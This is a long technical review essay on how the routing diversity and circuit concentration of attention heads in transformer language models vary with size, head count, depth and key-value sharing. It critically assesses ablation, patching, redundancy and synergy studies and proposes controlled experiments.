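In *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of ambiguous words, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that removing individual heads does much less damage in a larger model. They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the adjective shows whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. They measured how well the distance between a model's vectors for the two uses predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The distances explained 15 per cent of the variation in ratings for Pythia-14M and 52 per cent for Pythia-410M.

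They selected heads that attended from the noun to the adjective, two in the smaller model and six in the larger one, and set their query and key matrices to zero. The heads could still copy information, but their attention no longer depended on which tokens were present. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

In Pythia-14M, ablating the selected heads lowered the explained variation by 0.03 more than ablating the comparison heads did. In Pythia-410M the difference was 0.001, so the effect was about 30 times as large in the smaller model. However, the 0.03 comes from the smaller model's best layer, while the 0.001 is an average over layers. The contrast between best layers is even sharper, because in the larger model's best layer, ablating the selected heads had no greater effect than ablating the comparison heads.

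The number of heads can explain much of the gap. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, so one head is 4.2 per cent of the smaller model's total and 0.26 per cent of the larger one's. If damage were proportional to the share of heads removed, removing the same number of heads would do about 16 times as much damage to the smaller model. How the heads were chosen may explain some of the rest. In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott chose heads that behaved consistently across altered sentences, and these are not necessarily the most important heads for the original sentences.

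The heads in the larger model also had broader functions. Several still attended to the clue when it was further away, as in "friendly sort of lamb", or when it was a verb. In Pythia-14M, only one head still attended to the clue at the greater distance, and verbs and nouns involved almost entirely different heads. So a larger model can depend less on each head even though its heads are more versatile.

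Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model have overlapping functions, in line with the findings of Michel and colleagues. But removing a head could do little damage either because the model divides the work among many heads, so that each contributes little, or because other heads take over after the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

Oskin found clear signs of self-repair. In the GPT-2-sized model, removing important components lowered the predicted token's score by only 42 to 50 per cent of the amount their contributions implied. The remaining components made up the difference.

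The results for earlier answers look more like a division of work. In Qwen2.5-72B, the top ten heads carry 0.28 of the effect, and knocking them out leaves 0.75. With strong self-repair, much more than 0.75 would remain. In all 22 models, the share that the ten heads carry and the share that remains without them add up to between 0.88 and 1.08. The effect is more widely spread in the largest models, but there is little sign that other heads compensate. (Removing heads both separately and together would be a more direct way to tell the two explanations apart.)

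### Where the results still conflict

Distinguishing counts from shares resolves much of the disagreement between these studies. It does not explain why ten heads account for less of the earlier answer's effect in the largest models, even though these models need some of the fewest components to preserve a prediction.

The selected heads must reproduce the full change in log-odds to score 1 on Armstrong's test, but to pass Oskin's, the selected components only have to keep the original token ahead of its nearest rival. If the full model gives a token a 10-point lead, components that give it a 0.1-point lead still pass. A large model could therefore preserve its prediction with a few components even if many others normally strengthen it.

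The tests also cover different parts of the computation. Armstrong patches heads at every position after the first answer, whereas Oskin removes components at only one position. A deeper model has more layers in which to prepare information at earlier positions, which could leave less to compute at the last position. A quarter to a third of the components in Oskin's sufficient sets are attention channels, so a set of eight would typically include two or three, whereas ten whole heads contain hundreds.

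The tasks also differ, and the same task can be harder for smaller models. Pythia-70M answers the copying task correctly only 30 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the band, while the four larger models score at least 93 per cent. On ambiguous words, Pythia-410M does far better than Pythia-14M. Some of the change in the number of heads may therefore come from larger models learning the task properly, rather than from spreading the same computation across more heads.

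## Which part of model size matters

A larger model usually has more heads and layers, and it may also have a different attention design and more training. Any of these could change routing diversity. To find out which of them do, researchers have to vary one at a time, and few experiments have done so.

### More heads at the same width

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained models with a fixed width of 512 and 4 to 16 heads per layer. They measured how distinct the heads are by averaging each head's attention over many texts and calculating one minus the cosine similarity for every pair of heads. The score ranges from 0 for heads with the same average pattern to 1 for heads that attend to no tokens in common.

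| Heads | Dimensions per head | Distinctness | Attention entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | about 85 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | about 43 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

Adding heads therefore makes routing more diverse between heads, but each head spreads its attention over fewer tokens. If the entropies use natural logarithms, a typical head attends to the equivalent of 25 tokens in the 4-head model and 8 tokens in the 16-head model.

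These two changes are partly the same, because heads with narrower attention overlap less by chance, even if they haven't specialised. Suppose each head attends equally to k random tokens in a 100-token text. Two such heads have an expected distinctness of 1 − k/100, which is 0.75 for 25 tokens and 0.92 for 8. The measured rise of 0.43 is much larger than the 0.17 in this example, so narrower attention probably doesn't explain all of it.

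The heads also get narrower as their number increases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more heads from the effect of narrower ones.

It is also unclear whether ordinary transformers would behave the same way. The Dual-Stream model splits the residual stream into two parts, one updated only by attention and the other only by the feed-forward networks. In these runs, the value and output steps could mix information between heads only through a single number for each pair of heads. Kerce and Fox think this restriction encourages heads to specialise, but they don't report distinctness for a model without it.

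The models are also very small. The basic version has six layers and about 23M parameters, and the models were trained on three passes through a collection of school materials. Kerce and Fox report no repeated runs with different random seeds. They give a loss of 2.84 for six heads in this experiment but 2.48 in another with apparently the same set-up. That gap is six times as large as the difference in loss between 4 and 16 heads.

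Adding heads improves a model only up to a point. *SAS* (2025) describes models of width 768 with 1 to 96 heads. Perplexity falls from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12, then rises as the heads become narrower. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that more heads made learning more efficient on artificial tasks, but making heads larger helped little beyond a minimum size.

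In one of these tasks, the model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones, and the model must learn which three. In a one-layer model with eight heads, the loss fell in sudden steps. At one step, two heads that had attended almost uniformly began to focus on the three bits that determined one output. A model with more heads may have more chances to find such patterns.

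Width alone may matter less. The two Qwen3 models with similar entropy patterns in *Sparse Growing Transformer* have different widths but the same number of layers and heads. Together with the Dual-Stream results, this suggests that the number or size of heads affects the spread of attention more than parameter count does, although neither study tests this directly.

### Heads that share keys and values

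In multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head (KV). Multi-query attention is the extreme case, in which all query heads share one key-value head. The table shows all three designs for a layer with four query heads (Q).

| Design | Which key-value head each query head uses |
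|---|---|
| Multi-head | Q1 → KV1, Q2 → KV2, Q3 → KV3, Q4 → KV4 |
| Grouped-query, two groups | Q1 and Q2 → KV1, Q3 and Q4 → KV2 |
| Multi-query | Q1, Q2, Q3 and Q4 → KV1 |

Attention heads share keys and values to save memory, because a model generating text stores them for all earlier tokens. According to *GQA* (2023), an intermediate number of groups gives better quality than multi-query attention and uses less memory than multi-head attention.

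Q1 and Q2 can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ. But if they attend to the same token, they read the same value vector. Removing KV1 also disables both. They are therefore less independent in a head graph than two heads in a multi-head model.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention design determines how concentrated a circuit is more reliably than size does. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, on three tasks:

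- **Indirect objects.** The model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed over a mango, and has to name Mary as the recipient.
- **Induction.** The model has to complete a repeated pair of random tokens, as in Xu's test.
- **Factual recall.** The model completes facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh used both the facts that each model knew and the facts that all three models in a family knew.

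Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, aiming for the most damage each time, and counted the removals needed to destroy 80 per cent of the performance. For example, if a model favours "Mary" over "John" by 1.0 and three removals reduce this lead to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.15, the count is 3. A lower count means the circuit is concentrated in fewer heads.

| Model | Query heads | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
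|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Every Qwen2.5 model has a lower count than every Pythia model on every task. Within Pythia, the counts show no consistent trend with size. They also depend heavily on the test. Pythia-6.9B needs 4 removals on the facts it gets right but 93 on the easier set that all three models get right.

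Pythia-160M does worse than chance on the induction test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the same model copied repeated words correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, so the failure may come from the form of the test.

A more serious problem is that one removal affects more query heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Removing a head in Pythia disables one query head. Venkatesh explains that removing a key-value head in Qwen2.5 disrupts every query head that shares it, which is six or seven heads in these models. The table converts the Qwen2.5 counts to query heads on this basis, but the results are upper limits because some removals could affect the same group.

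| Task | Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B | Qwen2.5, as counted | Qwen2.5, in query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2 to 3 | 1 | up to 6 or 7 |
| Induction | 22 to 28 | 2 to 6 | up to 14 to 42 |
| Facts the family knows | 50 to 93 | 1 | up to 6 or 7 |

By query-head count, Qwen2.5 is clearly more concentrated than Pythia only on factual recall. It may be no more concentrated on indirect objects or induction.

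Some of the damage may also be too general to identify a circuit. In the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first layer. All later layers depend on that layer, so removing part of it could disrupt many unrelated tasks. Removing heads in other layers did no comparable damage, but this only shows that the first layer is important. Measuring the effect on ordinary text would show whether the damage is specific to these tasks.

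*HydraHead* (2026) provides better evidence that a model with shared keys and values can have concentrated circuits. Qwen3-1.7B has 448 query heads, and removing about 1 per cent of them destroyed its ability to find a particular fact in a long text. Removing random heads did much less damage. The important heads were scattered across layers, so a single bottleneck in the first layer can't explain the result. However, the experiment has no multi-head model for comparison.

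### The abrupt change in factual recall

Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in Qwen2.5 between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. Disabling attention in the first layer lowers factual accuracy by 36.4 per cent in the 0.5B model, 97.2 per cent in the 1.5B model and 92.8 per cent in the 7B model. The top head for indirect objects also moves from the last layer to the first.

The number of query heads can't explain this large change, because the two smaller models both have 336. But they differ in depth, with 24 layers in the smaller one and 28 in the other. Three sizes are also too few to tell whether the rise between 0.5B and 1.5B is a sudden jump or steep but gradual.

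The circuit's location appears to change more than its concentration. Venkatesh writes that the 0.5B model needs eight removals on factual recall, but the results table lists one, the same as for the larger models. If the table is right, the circuits in all three models are equally concentrated by this measure.

### Attention design or model family

Besides their attention design, Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenisers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges these differences but considers attention design the simplest explanation, and calls for a controlled experiment with matched models. The prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions.

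An appeal to simplicity is weak when the models differ in so many ways. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models with 1.7B to 9B parameters perform number comparison. Qwen models of different sizes and designs consistently rely on a few localised heads, while models from other families work differently. Concentrated circuits could therefore be a feature of Qwen's training. Size still has an effect in models with grouped-query attention, since Armstrong found that the top ten heads carried a smaller share of the effect of an earlier answer in larger Qwen models.

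*GQA* turns a trained multi-head model into a grouped-query model by averaging the keys and values within each group. Researchers could run a better test by converting one Pythia model this way, training the converted and original versions for equally long on the same data, and counting the heads in each circuit. Any difference in concentration would come from the attention design or the conversion, since both versions would share the same earlier training. Until someone does this, comparing older small models with newer large ones is risky because, as Venkatesh notes, most leading models now share keys and values in some way.

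### More layers

Extra layers could help a model by doing something new or by repeating similar work more accurately. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, emphasise the value of differences between layers. They treat a model's prediction as the average of what its embedding, attention and feed-forward layers each contribute, and divide its error into two parts:

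error of the average = bias − diversity

Bias is the average squared distance between each layer's contribution and the correct answer. Diversity is the average squared distance between each layer's contribution and the mean contribution. Suppose the correct score for a token is 7 and two layers give 4 and 8. Their mean is 6, so the squared error is 1. The bias is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 and the diversity is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, so bias minus diversity equals the squared error.

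Diversity between layers helps only if it doesn't come with larger individual errors. If both layers gave 6, the diversity would be zero and the error would still be 1. Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that adding layers improves performance only when the layers behave differently, and that the benefit tends to shrink as more are added.

The paper's closest thing to a controlled test compares MobileLLM-125M with a version that reuses its layers. Reusing layers reduces average diversity from 12.2 to 1.8 but accuracy only from 46.3 to 45.6 per cent. Both models score close to chance on several tasks, so the small drop is little evidence for or against the theory. The reported values also don't fit the formula, since MobileLLM-125M has a bias of 23.3 and an error of 23.0. This is probably because bias and error were calculated from probabilities instead of the raw scores the formula uses.

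Feed-forward layers account for most of the measured diversity. This diversity therefore describes differences between the layers' predictions, and two layers could differ in their predictions even if their heads attended to the same tokens.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that the middle layers of Pythia-410M all change the residual stream by similarly small amounts for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The exceptions are usually the first tokens of documents, which barely change in these layers. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer changes the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

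They also fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which were trained to study the effects of size and data, with a formula that separates width, depth and training data. The part of the loss due to limited depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth, with an estimated exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. They think this is probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

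Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, show how both views can be right. In their simplified model, every layer makes its own prediction from the same text, and the output is the average. For L layers, the loss is

loss = C + (A − C) / L

A is the average squared error of a single layer, and C is the part of that error that the layers share. If A is 10 and C is 2, the loss is 10 with one layer, 4 with four layers and 2.5 with sixteen. Extra layers can all perform the same function and still reduce the loss, as long as their errors differ. If their errors were identical, C would equal A and the loss would stay at 10. In Kamigaito and colleagues' terms, the four-layer model has a bias of 10 and a diversity of 6.

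The benefit of depth also depends on the task. One layer with softmax attention was enough when the model only had to copy a label from the most similar token, but more layers kept helping when it had to average the labels of the two most similar tokens. This model has no circuits in which one head depends on another, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, so we can't use it to learn how depth affects such circuits.

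If large models use much of their depth for averaging, they may contain many near-copies of the same heads. More heads would then contribute to a task and each would matter less, as in some of the ablation results, even without any new kind of routing. The participation coefficient might not change, because copying every head in a graph doubles a head's connections to each community but leaves the proportion going to each community the same.

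### Training time

Models of different sizes may also be at different stages of development after the same amount of training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters by measuring how much attention each head gave to the previous token in ten English stories. The study used nine random seeds per size and 16 checkpoints.

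At every size, the strongest previous-token head emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all models, based only on the training step, explained 95 per cent of the variation. The remaining differences were related to size. In smaller models, attention to the previous token started to rise later, rose more slowly and reached a lower peak.

The lower peak may partly result from having fewer heads. Trott took the highest value among all the heads in a model, and Pythia-410M has 384 heads while Pythia-14M has 24. Even if the heads in both models followed the same distribution, the larger model would tend to have a higher maximum. Comparing Pythia-14M's maximum with the maximum among 24 random heads from Pythia-410M would remove this advantage.

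In Pythia-14M, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. A comparison across sizes therefore has to identify heads by what they do rather than by their position.

Chance plays a larger role in more complex abilities. Baherwani and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence containing "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" with "9". All the 160M and 410M models learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, although larger models learned it faster on average.

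To find out what had changed, they took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. Changing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint was held back because it had not learned where to attend. It also means that two models of the same size can have quite different routing at the same training step, so comparing only one seed per size could make a chance difference look like an effect of size.

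A difference of a few hundred steps in when previous-token heads first appear should matter little by the end of Pythia's 143,000 steps. But other aspects of routing develop much later. In OLMo 1B, for example, most first-token heads appeared after 117 billion tokens. Comparing models at one checkpoint can therefore confuse the effect of size with differences in how far routing has developed, even late in training.

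### How to design a clean test

A clean test would start with one small model and change one property at a time, using the same training data and tokeniser throughout.

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Size of the residual stream | Layers, heads, dimensions per head |
| Head count | Heads per layer | Layers, width, dimensions per head |
| Depth | Number of layers | Width, heads per layer, dimensions per head |
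| Attention design | Query heads per key-value head | Layers, width, query heads |

Adding heads while keeping the width and the dimensions per head fixed makes the attention matrices larger. This avoids the main problem with the Dual-Stream experiment, in which the heads became smaller. Pythia's existing pairs can't fully replace the width comparison because head size can also differ within a pair. For example, Pythia-6.9B has larger heads than Pythia-2.8B.

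Each model needs to be trained with several random seeds, and models that share a seed should see the training data in the same order. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes a mistake in comparing models with 10 and 32 heads. Initializing 32 heads used more random numbers, so the two models saw the data in different orders even with the same seed. Using a separate seed for the data order solves the problem.

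Researchers should also compare several checkpoints at the same number of training tokens and at the same loss. If a difference in diversity appears at equal tokens but disappears at equal loss, the larger model may only be further along in the same development.

At each checkpoint, every model should process the same fixed texts instead of writing its own answers. Every graph should keep the same proportion of possible edges, and a second analysis should keep the same number of connections per head. When models have different numbers of heads, researchers could also draw equal numbers of heads at random from matching layers and rebuild the graphs.

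Each graph needs its own null model that preserves the order of the layers and the number of connections per head. Suppose the average participation coefficient is 0.50 in a small model and 0.62 in a large one, while their randomised graphs score 0.45 and 0.57. The raw coefficient rises by 0.12, but the excess over chance is 0.05 in both models, so there is no sign of a real change. A study should also report the number of communities, because it limits the coefficient, and separately analyse heads that mostly attend to a sink.

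Finally, the difference between sizes has to be larger than the differences between seeds. If the excess differs by 0.03 between seeds of the same model, a difference of 0.02 between two single models is weak evidence that size has an effect. A consistent increase in the width comparison would be evidence that parameter count itself has an effect, because the numbers of heads and layers are fixed. An increase that appeared only when heads or layers were added would be an effect of the model's shape.

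## What routing diversity says about coordination inside a model

If a clean test showed that participation coefficients rise with model size, whether the parts of larger models work together more closely would still depend on what "working together" means.

### Three senses of coordination

Components are coordinated in the weakest sense if their activity varies together. Two heads that both respond to line breaks would qualify, even if neither affects the other. Components are coordinated in a stronger sense if one uses another's output, as an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head.

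Coordination can also mean that a result depends on several components at once. For example, if one head copies the first word of a pair and another copies the second, the model needs both copies to compute whether the words match.

| Sense | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Components vary together | Correlated activity, similar queries | Overlapping weights |
| One component uses what another wrote | Changing what passes between them | Overlapping weights, correlated activity |
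| A result needs several components at once | Removing them separately and together | Removing one at a time, joint patterns in their activity |

Patching effects are the only type of edge for a head graph that comes close to showing that one head uses another's output. They cannot show that a result needs two heads at once, which would require edges that measure the heads' joint effect on the result.

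### From participation to coordination

The argument that higher participation means more coordination has three premises:

1. In larger models, the connections of heads spread over more communities.
2. These connections carry information between the communities.
3. The model uses that information jointly.

No published study has established the first premise for attention heads with a suitable baseline. Even if it is true, an even spread of connections across communities can mean that heads have not specialised. Suppose a model has 20 identical heads, all equally connected and divided into four communities of five. Each head has a participation coefficient of about 0.75, the maximum for four communities, although one head could do everything that all 20 do together.

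Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out a similar ambiguity in the word "integration", which can mean that parts behave as one or that different parts cooperate. Cooperation requires the parts to differ, so a rise in participation could show cooperation only alongside evidence that the heads still do different things. Huang and colleagues found that the heads that mattered most for reasoning puzzles in Llama 3.2 3B tended to have low participation, so high participation is not a sign of importance either.

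The second premise can fail because heads may be correlated without exchanging information. Suppose a line break raises the activity of two heads, and each head's activity also varies independently by the same amount. Their activity would have a correlation of 0.5, but removing one head would not change the other. All the heads in a model process the same text, so many edges in a functional graph may come from shared input. Weights show only which exchanges are possible, and Fernando and Guitchounts found at most weak alignment between what one layer writes and what the next responds to.

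Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether later layers use what earlier ones write:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded what an earlier layer added to the residual stream.
2. They subtracted this contribution from the input of a later layer.
3. They recomputed only the later layer and measured how much its own contribution changed, relative to its usual size.

If the later layer normally writes a vector of length 10, and the change has length 4, the disturbance is 0.4. The layers in between do not run again, so the test isolates direct dependence. In Qwen3 8B, subtracting the contributions of middle layers generally caused the largest disturbances, and Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern in four other models.

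This is better evidence of use than a correlation, but the measure does not correct for how much a layer writes, and a layer that writes more tends to cause a larger disturbance whatever it writes. The measure also treats whole layers as units, so it cannot show whether heads in different communities use each other's output.

### Shared activity in GPT-2 medium

Measures of shared activity over time are especially sensitive to the text. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) combined two measures from brain research into a single index. The first, integration, depends on how closely activity at one token relates to activity many tokens later, and its score is highest when that relationship is at a level typical of the waking brain. The second, metastability, is high when units repeatedly move in and out of sync with each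 other.

They recorded 128 units of GPT-2 medium's residual stream while the model generated 256 tokens, with 15 runs in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Average index |
|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.41 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to late weights | 0.19 |
| Reasoning prompts, most late heads removed | 0.17 |
| Reasoning prompts, very random choice of tokens | −0.19 |
| Prompts to repeat a word or phrase | −0.58 |

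Of the comparisons with normal reasoning, the paper reports only the one with random token choice as significant after correcting for multiple tests. However, its averages and standard errors imply a test statistic of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition, not the 2.48 it reports.

Choosing tokens more randomly also produces different text, which could change the index even if the model's parts interact in the same way. The results from the damaged models are hard to interpret for a related reason, because Ugail and Howard damaged the last four layers but recorded much earlier ones, which the damage could affect only by changing the generated text. The index therefore measures shared variation at one model size and is weak evidence of whether components use each other's output.

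### Redundancy and synergy

Redundancy and synergy, which some head graphs use as edge weights, can also help describe how a model uses heads together. Suppose each of two heads carries one bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If both heads always carry the same bit and the answer is that bit, either head is enough, so the information is redundant. If the bits are independent and the answer is whether they match, neither head alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it, so the information is synergistic.

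The table compares these cases with one in which the answer consists of both bits and each head supplies its own.

| The answer | Information from one head | Loss after removing one head | Loss after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that both heads carry | 1 bit | none | 1 bit |
| Two separate bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Whether two bits match | none | 1 bit | 1 bit |

We can distinguish the three cases by removing two heads separately and then together. The joint loss minus the two separate losses is 1 if the heads are redundant, 0 if they contribute separately and −1 if both are needed to produce the answer.

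The choice of performance measure can distort this test. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the correct token's score is above 5, and two heads each add 3 to that score. Removing either head makes the answer wrong, so the heads seem to work only in combination, even though their contributions simply add up. Measuring the score instead of accuracy would avoid this.

The amount of synergy also depends on how we define it. Suppose the answer is 1 only if two independent bits are both 1. The minimum rule, which counts the smaller of the two heads' individual amounts of information about the answer as redundant, gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas get 0.31 bits with a definition based on how much one could reveal about the answer without revealing either input bit.

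### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues built synergy graphs that describe how the activity of two heads at one token predicts their activity at the next. To find the most synergistic heads, they ranked each model's heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other.

They call the middle layers a synergistic core, in contrast to the mostly redundant early and late layers. They report that the core appears in all four model families they tested but not in randomly initialised networks.

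*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) also reports redundancy in early layers. In three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, every group of three early-layer heads with a reported result was redundant. However, nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer shared the same amount of information, 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the value an estimate would give if all 500 samples were treated as different. The uniformity may therefore come from the sample size rather than the heads.

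Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems the most, followed by adding it to random heads and then to redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B and tested it on mathematics questions.

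In another experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half the heads of a 1.5B Qwen model. With reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These experiments do not separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth, because the most synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers would show whether synergy itself matters.

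A more basic problem is that the minimum rule compares amounts of information without considering their content. Suppose two unrelated heads each carry one bit about their own next level of activity and nothing about each other's. Each provides one bit about the pair's future, so the rule counts one bit as redundant, even though the two bits concern different heads. Under Zhang and colleagues' full formulas, this pair has two bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. Two uncoordinated heads can therefore score as highly synergistic because each head's activity predicts its own next level.

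Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources. (Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study.) They require evidence of emergence to show synergy about a task-relevant outcome, whereas the synergistic core reflects synergy about the heads' own future activity. The interventions are therefore good evidence that models rely on these heads, but weak evidence that models rely on them jointly. Neither study reports removing each head in a pair alone and then both together, which would test joint reliance directly.

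The studies also do not establish a trend with model size, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescale the scores within each model, and Zhang and colleagues compare their three sizes of Qwen3 only in plots. Riedl and Rosas expect increasingly capable systems to shift from redundancy towards synergy when resources are limited. They also say that depth increases synergy and width reduces it, but they cite no measurement. If they are right, larger models could have more or less synergy depending on their depth and width.

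### A transformer with an added router

In *Directional Routing in Transformers*, Taylor (2026) built a coordinating mechanism into a 433M-parameter model. Each layer has a router, a small network that takes the average of the text's vectors as input and selects which parts of each head's output to suppress. Routing here means controlling each head's output, rather than moving information between tokens.

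Each head has four learned directions, and the router gives each direction a weight r between 0 and 1. If o is the head's output and d is a direction of length 1, then

new output = o − Σ r · (o · d) · d

For example, if the output is (3, 4) and the router gives the direction (1, 0) a weight of 0.5, the new output is (1.5, 4).

Disabling the routers reduced the model's accuracy on an induction test from 93.4 per cent to zero. According to the abstract, removing the strongest induction head left 98.6 per cent of the original accuracy. The detailed results instead describe removing three induction heads together, which left an accuracy of 92.5 per cent, or 99 per cent of the original. Removing a set of control heads reduced accuracy more, leaving 86.6 per cent. The heads Taylor identified as induction heads may therefore not be the most important for the test.

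Taylor concludes that the heads are replaceable but the mechanism that coordinates them is not. But the comparison is uneven, because disabling the routers changes the output of all 144 heads, whereas the other test removes only three. The model was also trained with the suppression in place, so disabling it gives later layers inputs unlike those in training.

Some of the effect may come from filtering rather than coordination. With the prompt "The capital of France is", disabling the routers lowers the score for "Paris" from 4.73 to −6.21, but setting every weight to 0.5 lowers it only to 4.10, even though constant weights cannot adapt to the text. Similarly, disabling the router does the most damage in layer 9, where routing varies least between kinds of text.

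On ordinary text, setting the weights to even the best constant value raises perplexity from 15 to 3,575. However, this test gives every direction the same weight, so it does not show how much the model depends on adapting to the text and how much on giving different directions different weights.

Taylor trained the model only once. Ordinary transformers have no router, and he leaves open whether they coordinate heads in a similar way through the residual stream. His results still show that a model can depend heavily on something that a graph of heads leaves out. Even an accurate participation coefficient for every head would not reveal the router's importance.

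### Consequences for inspecting models

People who inspect models often want to find the components responsible for a behaviour to explain or change it. If more heads contribute to the behaviour, examining any one of them reveals less. Armstrong found that the top ten heads carry a smaller share of an earlier answer's effect in the largest models, which is a reason to expect this problem to grow.

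Joint effects make inspection harder still. Riedl and Rosas argue that synergistic information cannot be attributed to individual parts, so methods that explain a model one part at a time will miss it. Testing combinations of heads soon requires a lot of computation, since GPT-2 small has about 490,000 groups of three heads and Pythia-12B has about 500 million.

Observing one attention head at a time misses synergistic information, which appears only when heads are considered together. Removing one head at a time can miss redundant information, because other heads still carry it. Using both methods therefore reduces the risk of missing a relevant head.

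Some findings also suggest that circuit analysis will remain workable. Oskin found that a few components at the last position were often enough to preserve a prediction, including in models with billions of parameters. In Armstrong's largest Qwen model, removing a single direction from the residual stream eliminated most of the effect of an earlier answer, although the top ten heads carried little of that effect. An inspector could study that direction without first identifying every head that reads it.

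The case for circuit analysis seems to me stronger than the case against it for simple behaviours such as these, because researchers have found small targets to test by intervention. The case is much less clear for tasks that require many pieces of information at once, because few experiments test heads jointly. A higher participation coefficient would not resolve this, because it does not measure how many heads a behaviour needs. None of these studies links routing diversity to goals, agency or experience, so an inspector could not use it as a sign of them.

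Communities could still make joint effects easier to test. Riedl and Rosas recommend a full information decomposition only for systems of up to about five parts, and suggest grouping heads into a few functional modules. Wang's map divides most of GPT-2 small's heads into five communities, so an experimenter could test all 32 combinations of keeping or removing them. Heads with high participation would be the hardest to group, so the experimenter could move them between groups and check whether the result changes.
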